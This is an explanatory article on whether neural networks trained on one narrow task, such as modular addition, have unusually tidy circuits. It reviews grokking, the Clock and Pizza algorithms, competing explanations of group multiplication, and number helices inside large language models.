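# Are circuits in narrowly trained neural networks unusually tidy?

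## What narrow training and tidy circuits mean

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain, part by part, how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Some of its most complete explanations are of small networks trained on a single task, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a prime. Large language models learn from trillions of words on many subjects, and nobody has explained one as completely. Training on one task may make a network tidier inside, and if so, results from these small networks could mislead people about large systems. The small networks may also look tidy for other reasons, such as their size and the effort researchers spend on each one.

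Explanations of this kind are needed because nobody writes a network's inner workings by hand. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. To recover these mechanisms, researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

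### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the neurons produce for a particular input are called activations.

Language models are transformers, networks that process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Later circuit research has largely adopted the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which starts off the token's residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the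 original vector and everything that earlier layers wrote. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which are blocks of ordinary neurons, work on each token separately. Because layers only add to the stream, an early layer can pass information directly to a late one. However, the stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1.

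A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. One feature might be that a sentence is in French, and another that an image contains a curve. Many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal alternative, an image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. A common explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. This can work when few features are present at once, but features that overlap interfere with each other.

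A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers choose what counts as a part. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used whole attention heads and MLP blocks in one set of experiments, which gave between 234 and 1,188 parts per model, and single neurons in another, which gave between 229,376 and 350,208. Some researchers instead use the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features.

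### How researchers test a circuit

The simplest test is ablation, which replaces a part's activation with zero or with its average to see what breaks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations encode that the text is in English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a part spoils the answer if the part matters for any of these, so the test doesn't show which one the part handles.

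Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one part's activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that part handles the difference between the two landmarks. Repeating the swap for every part shows where the difference matters. Using activations saved from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate the parts that track language.

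The result also depends on the direction of the copying. Patching from an altered prompt into the original shows which parts the behaviour needs, while patching from the original into the altered prompt shows which parts are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a part C that gives the right output only if parts A and B are both right. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so A looks important. Restoring A alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, because B is still wrong, so A looks irrelevant. If C needs only one of the two, the pattern reverses. Real models contain backup heads that become active when a researcher disables the usual one, and in one measurement they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

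All such results hold only for the prompts tested, and they may not combine with each other. One of the best-known circuits, in the small language model GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Researchers have used it as a reference for judging automated methods. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that a measurement of one attention head in a circuit like this predicts the effect of changes elsewhere only if the experiment could have detected an interaction between the heads involved.

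### What makes a circuit tidy

In everyday use "tidy" runs together at least six properties, which researchers measure in different ways or, in one case, hardly measure at all.

Circuit size is the number of parts in a circuit, or their share of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the aim of circuit analysis as identifying minimal subnetworks. But according to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers typically show that a set of parts is sufficient without claiming that it is the smallest, so published sizes are closer to upper limits. Modularity is the degree to which the whole network divides into groups with many links within them and few between them. Researchers can compute it without knowing what any of the groups do.

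Li and Subramani gave working definitions of two more. Consistency is the degree to which a task's circuit recurs across inputs. They extracted a separate circuit Cᵢ for each example and defined the task circuit S as the parts that appear in at least a chosen share of the examples, such as half. The score is the average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|, the fraction of each example's circuit that is also in S. Specificity is the degree to which a task's circuit differs from those of other tasks. They measured it as the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average accuracy lost on that same task when other tasks' circuits are ablated. Suppose that removing the addition circuit lowers a model's accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the circuits for five other tasks lowers it by 55 points on average. The specificity is then only 5 points, because the "addition circuit"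 consists mostly of parts that all the tasks depend on.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. A common check is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices in such a check, including the size of the parts ablated, the value that replaces an activation and the token positions affected. The score depends on these choices, so two circuits with the same score may have passed quite different tests.

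That leaves readability to humans, which has no agreed numerical measure. Often a circuit counts as readable if the researchers managed to write down what each part does. Sharkey and colleagues set a harder standard by defining understanding as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

A network can do well on one of these and badly on another. With heads and MLP blocks as the parts, Li and Subramani found that the common circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit, but the specificity gap was only 0.7 points. With the same models, tasks and extraction method but neurons as the parts, coverage fell to 3.9% and the gap rose to 29.4 points. Small, separate circuits can also lack readability. A network that stored each memorised answer in its own neuron would have such circuits, but a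 reader would learn no rule from them. In a network that performs only one task, specificity cannot be measured because there is no second circuit to compare, which accounts for some of the neatness of single-task networks.

### Three kinds of narrowness

Narrow training means training a network from scratch on one task or on a small, uniform set of inputs. A clear example is the one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which was trained only on addition modulo 113. Narrow training contrasts with multitask training, in which one network learns several distinct tasks at once, and with broad pretraining on large, varied data such as web text.

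Narrow analysis restricts the questions researchers ask about a model without changing how it was trained. For example, GPT-2 learned from varied web text, but the researchers who described its circuit for John and Mary looked at only one sentence pattern. The extreme case is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others while a model answered a single prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied such graphs mainly to avoid interference weights, which are connections that superposition produces and that make it harder to describe the model as a whole. A clean graph is therefore clean partly because researchers chose to look at one prompt.

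Narrow fine-tuning is further training of a broadly pretrained model on one small topic or behaviour. Developers now usually pretrain a language model and then adapt it, as Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. In their experiments, they fine-tuned pretrained models on separate datasets, including one of medical questions. A model adapted this way starts with everything it learned in pretraining, so its internal structure is poor evidence of what narrow training alone would produce.

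### Two opposed predictions

In a forum exchange about narrow analysis, Chris Olah, a co-author of both papers on transformer circuits and superposition described above, gave a reason to expect narrow training to produce tidy networks. He argued that real language models seem to use superposition extensively, so many other circuits probably lie on top of the one under study. A researcher who looks at a narrow slice of inputs will miss them, and the explanation may fail when broader inputs activate them. A network trained only on a toy task, by contrast, has so much free capacity that its features may not need to overlap at all. If some do, a researcher who studies the network over its whole training distribution will at least see that part of its performance remains unexplained. Olah therefore thought he might prefer a toy network to a narrow study of a real one, though he conceded that a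 toy network sidesteps superposition and may not represent what larger models do.

In this argument, tidiness depends on a network's capacity relative to the number of features it has to store. Being small doesn't make a network tidier if its task is broad. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, for example, treats superposition as a main obstacle to reading the weights directly. By the same logic, a broadly trained network could be tidy if it were large enough, though nobody knows how large that would be.

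Jacob Hilton and colleagues expected something close to the opposite. Their diversity hypothesis, which they tested on agents that play the video game CoinRun, is that a network usually forms features people can interpret if and only if its training data are varied enough. The data must vary at the same level of abstraction as the features. A game can have endlessly varied layouts, for example, and still draw every object from the same few pictures. They reasoned that people can make sense of a feature only if it is fairly general, and that a network trained on few or similar examples can succeed by memorising them, so it doesn't need to form general features. They were less sure that diverse data would lead to interpretable features, since the features must also be relevant to the task. But they expected the two to go together often, because a lack of diversity is usually what limits generalisation.

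The two predictions conflict less often than they seem to. Olah's argument is about how much a network has to represent, and applies mainly to whether circuits overlap. Hilton and colleagues focused on how varied the examples are and whether people can read the resulting features. Addition modulo a prime is a single task, but its examples can be varied enough to make a general rule worth learning, so a tidy result there is consistent with both arguments. A network with ample capacity and few distinct examples would be a sharper test, because one would expect little overlap on Olah's reasoning and unreadable features on Hilton's.

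### What else differs

Comparing a toy network with a frontier model does not isolate the effect of broader training, because much else differs too, most obviously size. The network of Nanda and colleagues had vectors of 128 numbers and 512 MLP neurons, for a total of about 227,000 parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. Its total is roughly twelve million times that of the toy network.

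The tasks also differ in kind. Modular addition has one right answer for every input and a compact mathematical structure that a network can exploit. Predicting the next word of a web page has neither, and depends on many arbitrary facts that no short rule generates. A circuit for modular addition may therefore be readable more because of the task's structure than because the network learned no other tasks.

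An explanation of the addition network can also be checked on every possible input, because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of these pairs and tested it on all the rest. No one can check an explanation of a language model on every input, and the best available check is a sample of prompts.

The addition network's training differed from large-scale pretraining much more in repetition than in length relative to model size. The network made 40,000 passes over about 3,800 examples, whereas large-scale pretraining, as Han and colleagues note, often makes a single pass over its data. Counting repeats, the addition network saw about 675 examples per parameter. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) puts the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, trained on 32 trillion tokens, at about 650 tokens per active parameter.

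Training that repeats data also tends to use stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a chosen coefficient. For the addition network the fraction was 0.001 × 1, or one part in a thousand. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro it was at most 0.0002 × 0.1, which is fifty times smaller. Over 40,000 steps, the stronger setting shrinks a weight almost to zero unless training keeps restoring it, and Nanda and colleagues credit weight decay with removing the memorised answers from their network. In single-pass pretraining, according to Han and colleagues, weight decay mainly keeps training stable. Repetition and weight decay are also hard to vary separately, because *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model needs more weight decay the more often it sees the same data. For a model of 30 million parameters, the best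 coefficient rose as high as 1.6.

Human effort is the hardest difference to quantify. Nanda and colleagues examined the embeddings, attention heads and individual neurons of their network, and assembled four lines of evidence for one behaviour. Li and Subramani automatically extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, using 1,000 examples per task. Even if the networks were equally tidy, the automated procedure would probably produce less clean explanations.

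## Modular addition learned as the only task

Addition modulo 113 works like arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on this task. It received two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and scored each of the 113 possible answers. The input represented the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to show that 8 comes after 7, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the sums in its training data.

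The network soon memorised all of its training pairs, 30% of the full table, but still did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

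### Addition as rotation

The network represents each number as a point on a circle. It gives the number a the angle 2πka/p, where p is 113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. A total of p brings the point back to its start, so a larger total lands at the same point as its remainder after division by p.

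Write w for 2πk/p. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP layers combine these with the angle-addition formulas of school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights then compare the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

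cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The last step is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every input and can be stored in the weights. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the top score. The network does this at several frequencies k, and the total score of c is a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) over them.

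A twelve-hour clock is small enough to work by hand, and on it 8 + 6 should give 2. With k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 8 sits at 240° (cosine −0.5, sine −0.866) and 6 sits at 180° (cosine −1, sine 0). The formulas give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866, which correspond to 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, only 0.134 more than its neighbours 1 and 3, which each score cos 30° = 0.866.

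With k = 5, each hour is a 150° turn, so neighbouring hours land almost opposite each other on the circle. The answer 2 still scores 1, while 1 and 3 drop to −0.866.

| Answer c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.866 | −0.866 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.866 | 0.866 | 0 |
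| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 0 and 4, and the margin is 1. Doubling the weight on k = 1 alone would have raised the margin to only 0.268.

In addition modulo 113, a network that uses one frequency scores the right answer above the nearest wrong one by only 1 − cos(360°/113), or about 0.0015. This margin is the same for every frequency k, because 113 is prime and changing k only reorders the same 113 points on the circle. The network could enlarge the margin by scaling up its weights, but weight decay penalizes large weights. Combining several frequencies widens the margin with smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a wrong answer that is 8 away from the right one, which scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. An answer 16 away scores highly at both of those frequencies, but −0.56 at k = 52.

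### Tests of the explanation

The network could use 56 distinct frequencies, since k and 113 − k produce the same waves apart from a sign. Its embedding gave noticeable weight to six of them, and its later parts used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Five frequencies need ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each, and the residual stream has 128 dimensions. The network therefore had ample room to keep its features apart, and Olah expected a toy network to avoid superposition under that condition.

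The weights from the neurons to the answers reduced almost entirely to the same ten directions, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their size. A sum of five cosines, with one fitted coefficient for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores across all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency, and the other 79 fitted less well. The 44 neurons assigned to k = 14 contributed only to the k = 14 waves in the output. Two of the four attention heads helped to multiply the waves together, and the other two only enlarged the embeddings, which Nanda and colleagues suspect weight decay had kept too small.

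The researchers also removed the waves to test whether the network uses them, which a good fit alone doesn't prove. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, the error measure that training tries to lower. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output made the network do worse than uniform guessing. Replacing the activations of the 433 well-behaved neurons with the values the formulas predict raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. These results are unusually strong evidence that the explanation is faithful, because they cover both what the network needs and what is enough, over every possible input.

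Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. A description of one network's frequencies therefore doesn't apply to another, even when the task and training data are the same.

### How the clean circuit forms

The finished network looks tidy partly because the researchers examined it late in training. To follow its development, they went back to earlier stages and took two measurements based on the final five frequencies. They measured the loss with only those frequencies kept, to see how good the new circuit was by itself. They also measured the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, to see how much the network still relied on memorised answers.

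For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 the new circuit grew and the network came to rely on it for the training pairs, but the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. That loss fell suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised answers and the embedding became much more concentrated on a few frequencies. A researcher examining the network at pass 9,000 would have found a nearly complete addition circuit mixed with remnants of memorisation, even though the task was just as narrow then as at the end.

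Weight decay drives this process because memorising requires larger weights for every extra example, whereas the rule requires weights of the same size however many examples there are. Varma and colleagues explained grokking in 2023 as a competition between the memorising circuit and the circuit that implements the rule. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they used this explanation to predict two new effects and then observed both. One is ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule falls back to poor accuracy on unseen examples. The other is semi-grokking, a delayed jump that reaches only partial accuracy.

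Nanda and colleagues' results with other settings fit this picture. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the network memorised the training pairs and never formed the addition circuit. Weaker decay delayed grokking. With the prime 53, there were so few pairs to memorise that the network never learned the rule at the original weight decay, but it did when the decay was five times as strong. Networks trained with the prime 401, or on at least 60% of the pairs for 113, learned the rule without a delay. Those trained on more of the pairs for 113 used the same algorithm, so the delay isn't what makes a circuit tidy.

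The kind of constraint also matters. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, instead of weight decay. These also grokked and answered at least 99.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but their embeddings weren't concentrated on a few frequencies. On a scale where 0 means an even spread and values near 1 mean strong concentration, they scored 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for one-layer networks trained with weight decay on different shares of the same table. Dropout encourages redundancy, and Nanda and colleagues also suspect that these networks hadn't trained for long enough. A penalty that favours few non-zero weights prevented grokking. They tentatively suggest that this is because the algorithm uses few frequencies but many neurons, so pressure to use few neurons works against it.

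Beckmann and Queloz cite grokking as a first indication that predicting the next word can produce more than memorisation, and note that a network's internal complexity usually falls during the jump in test performance. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition with new examples at every step, test performance didn't lag behind training performance, though the network still learned the digits in sudden steps. Grokking appeared when they restricted the network to 700 examples. Pretraining that passes over its text once is more like the version with new examples, which limits the comparison with grokking. However, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, grokking also occurs on tasks other than arithmetic, and researchers can cause or prevent it by changing the size of the starting weights.

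### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks always learn the rotation algorithm, which they named the Clock. They trained many small transformers on addition modulo 59, using 80% of the pairs. In some, they weakened attention or fixed it to weight both numbers equally. Those networks often computed the sum by a different method, which the paper calls the Pizza.

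The Pizza algorithm also starts by placing a and b on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210°. All other pairs with a remainder of 2 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, either at 30° or 210° or at the centre itself. Each possible answer has its own line, and the points nearest to a line form two opposite slices of the circle, hence the name. The network must identify which pair of slices contains the midpoint. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. This in effect doubles the angle, so 210° becomes 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

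Absolute values are easy to build from the simple neurons in these networks, whereas the Clock has to multiply two activations together, a job that attention can do. The Pizza has a weakness in return. Its score for an answer c is

|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

which is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. When the two numbers lie opposite each other, the factor is zero. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. A Pizza network therefore relies on several circles to cover each other's blind spots.

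Zhong and colleagues used that extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. In a network with fixed attention, the score of the correct answer varied with a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With only one circle, the network answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly, and with three it answered 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention answered every pair correctly with three circles.

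Small design choices determined which algorithm a network learned. As attention strength increased, networks switched from learning Pizza to learning Clock over a narrow range, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn Clock. Some networks seemed to combine the two. Every network learned the same single task, so narrow training can't explain why their algorithms differed.

Many of the networks followed neither description. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed clean circles, and the shares for two, three and four layers were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, found some version of the rotation algorithm in every network that generalised after training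 with weight decay, including two-layer ones. The difference may come partly from the test, because Zhong and colleagues required a nearly perfect match to a wave, and a network that used waves less neatly could fail. They also varied attention in ways that Nanda and colleagues hadn't. Even so, their results suggest that the best-known accounts of this task come from a favourable subset of networks, and that adding layers is enough to make such networks rarer.

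*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one procedure. In a network trained with p = 59, each neuron in the group with frequency 15 responds to numbers spaced about 59/15 = 3.93 apart, so a neuron active for one number is also active for the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Each group narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several groups together leave only one. The Chinese Remainder Theorem identifies a number from its remainders in much the same way, though with exact spacing. The paper reports this pattern in a Clock network and in one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks. If that is right, the networks share an overall procedure but differ in how their neurons carry it out, so whether they have the same circuit depends on the level of description.

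### Rival explanations of group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (*A Toy Model of Universality*, 2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine elements of this group and of others, and proposed a single algorithm for all of them.

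In their account, the network turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and scores each possible answer by how close the product is to that answer's matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the scores become the sum of cosines worked out above. Rearrangements of five objects have six non-trivial basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations. The main network used two of them, which explained 84.8% of the variation in its scores. Networks with other starting weights used different representations and learned them in a different order. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks follow the same general principle but use different circuits.

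Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simplest case, which tracks only whether a rearrangement is even or odd. Instead, they found neurons that sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to the fifth place. For most neurons, the contribution from either input was almost constant within each set. Such a neuron does not fire when the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular set, but fires for many of those outside it. Combining enough of these yes-or-no facts identifies the answer.

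Stander and colleagues tested this by altering 128 trained networks. On their account, it matters whether the contributions from the two inputs cancel out, but the sign of the total is irrelevant. As this implies, flipping the sign of both contributions did no harm, while flipping only one reduced accuracy to 0%. The account also implies that neurons would work better if they took the absolute value of their input instead of setting negative values to zero. With that change, the networks still answered everything correctly and the loss fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits both explanations, and they couldn't reproduce the rest.

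Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed and that partly reconciles their accounts. The matrices are present, but they only swap around the vectors in a small, fixed set. In the main case for five objects, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron that measures where one of these vectors ends up can take only five values, and the rearrangements of the five objects that give the same value form a coset. A search for either matrices or cosets will therefore find signs of them.

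Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation more strictly, by writing a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network without running every input. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out too much, the guaranteed minimum falls towards zero. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on five objects, and ran three times faster than checking every input. They couldn't obtain any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The other 55% of networks may work differently, or the proof method may be too loose for them.

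This dispute arose under nearly ideal conditions. The networks were tiny, the researchers could examine every input, and mathematicians have studied the task for well over a century. Most neurons also followed a simple pattern almost exactly, so the networks were tidy by any structural measure. Capable researchers still interpreted the same set-up in incompatible ways, and it took targeted interventions to expose the disagreement. Clean structure helps researchers find an explanation, but it can also make a partly wrong explanation look convincing.

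### Circuit size and the learning rule

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tested how far a circuit's size depends on the learning rule, meaning the method that assigns each neuron its share of the error together with the optimiser that uses those shares to change the weights. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. Every learning rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based algorithm, and none produced the Pizza algorithm. The number of neurons involved varied widely, although researchers often treat a small circuit as a sign that a task needs only a small mechanism.

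The researchers measured a layer's effective size as (Σaⱼ)² / Σaⱼ², where aⱼ is the strength of neuron j's outgoing weights. For a layer of 256 neurons, this equals 256 if all neurons have equal strength and 1 if a single neuron has all of it. With the popular optimiser Adam, the first hidden layer had an effective size of about 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. The researchers then rescaled the error signals so that every neuron received a signal of the same size, and changed nothing else. The effective size rose to about 254. Training loss stayed within a few percent of its earlier value, and accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, the effective size was 332 without rescaling and 2,046 with it.

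The circuit becomes concentrated in fewer neurons because the Adam set-up adds weight decay to the error signal before rescaling both together. A neuron with a weak signal then gets an update that is mostly decay, and it shrinks. Rescaling only each neuron's decay, and not its error signal, also spread the circuit over 99% of the layer, whereas equalising the signals while keeping each neuron's ratio of signal to decay fixed left the circuit small. The concentration happened during the grokking delay, as did the removal of memorised answers. When a network first fitted its training data, nearly all its neurons took part equally. By the time it could answer unseen pairs, the circuit's effective size had fallen to roughly 60% of the layer.

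The circuit could also change after the network had learned the task. When Sager and colleagues switched a trained network to equalised signals, its effective size grew from 60% to more than 95% of the layer within 300 passes, while accuracy stayed above 98%. Pruning, which removes neurons until performance suffers, also left larger circuits after equalised training. In the wider networks, one pruning method left 138 to 229 neurons, compared with 33 to 98 after ordinary training, for the same algorithm.

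The spread-out circuit was more robust to the loss of random neurons, but the concentrated one adapted faster to subtraction. It took 640 passes, compared with 1,540 for the spread-out circuit and 1,410 for a new network. About two thirds of its advantage over the spread-out circuit came from the nearly unused neurons.

This mechanism probably doesn't explain the tidiness of Nanda and colleagues' network. They used AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the error signal, and Sager and colleagues found that a transformer trained with AdamW, with no decay on its normalisation settings, used most of its neurons. Whether the 113-hour network counts as small depends on the measure, since it has ten wave directions but uses 433 neurons to carry them. The optimiser also affected neuron use in a language model with 30 million parameters, where Adam with decay combined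 into the error signal left 24% of the MLP neurons nearly unused, compared with 0.9% for AdamW.

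## Addition inside general language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, so they offer a way to test whether broad pretraining leads to the same mechanism as training on addition alone. The comparison is inexact because the networks in the previous section mostly learned addition modulo a prime, whereas text mostly contains ordinary sums in decimal notation. Even a network trained only on ordinary sums may not use rotation. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add multi-digit numbers and found that it handled the digit positions in parallel, with different algorithms for different positions. They could explain its method in detail, including its poor performance on a rare kind of sum. So if a language model doesn't rotate numbers, the task may be the reason, rather than everything else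 the model has learned.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the rotation algorithm, the Clock, in three open language models with six to eight billion parameters. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.0% correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. All three read a number of this size as a single token, so the input doesn't split it into digits.

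In each model, the activations for a number a roughly follow a formula with nine terms, which are a itself and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The cosine and sine for one period, together with the a term, trace a helix. For period 10, the numbers 36 and 46 are at the same angle because they share a last digit, but 46 is higher on the helix.

To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum and overwrote the activations for the sum's first number with the formula's values for a different number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the new answer by up to 7.21. Copying the real activations raised it by 8.34, and a general-purpose statistical summary with nine dimensions raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore captures most of what the model needs for addition. On three of five other tasks, including division and multiplication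 by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, so the model's representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J computes the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for a+b, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. Most of this computation takes place in a small part of the model. Twenty of the 448 attention heads produced 84% of the heads' total effect. GPT-J still completed 80% of the sums when the researchers left 1% of the neurons (4,587) intact and set the rest to their averages. About 75% of that performance remained when they replaced the inputs of those neurons with values from a formula based on the helix. Nanda and colleagues made a similar replacement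 in their small network without losing any accuracy.

Kantamneni and Tegmark don't know how the MLPs turn two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses the angle-addition formulas, but they couldn't isolate this computation, and they point out that Nanda and colleagues hadn't isolated it in the small network either. This gap matters because the Clock and the Pizza both start from circles and differ in how they combine them. The evidence shows that the inputs and the answer are circular, but it doesn't show that the Clock connects them. The a+b helix also accounted for less of the behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, perhaps because Llama's MLPs have a different design. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models may combine the Clock with other methods.

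### Why the periods are 2, 5 and 10

Nanda and colleagues' networks used different frequencies in each training run, but the frequencies in language models vary much less. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every text-trained model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. Older word-embedding methods, which do no arithmetic, produce the same peaks. By this measure, the broadly trained models are more alike than the narrow ones, probably because of decimal notation.

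The peaks appear even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so a peak alone doesn't show that a model can use the pattern. Fu and colleagues trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, then tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text in order, scored no better than chance, even though its peak at period 10 was larger. A peak at period 10 means that the average positions of the ten last-digit groups differ. If the numbers within each group are scattered widely enough, the groups overlap and the classifier fails.

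By altering the text, Fu and colleagues showed that the transformer needed both the words around the numbers and other numbers nearby to form usable structure, and that varied text supplies both. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the peaks survived but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Swapping numbers between passages also weakened the structure, as did limiting each passage to one or two numbers.

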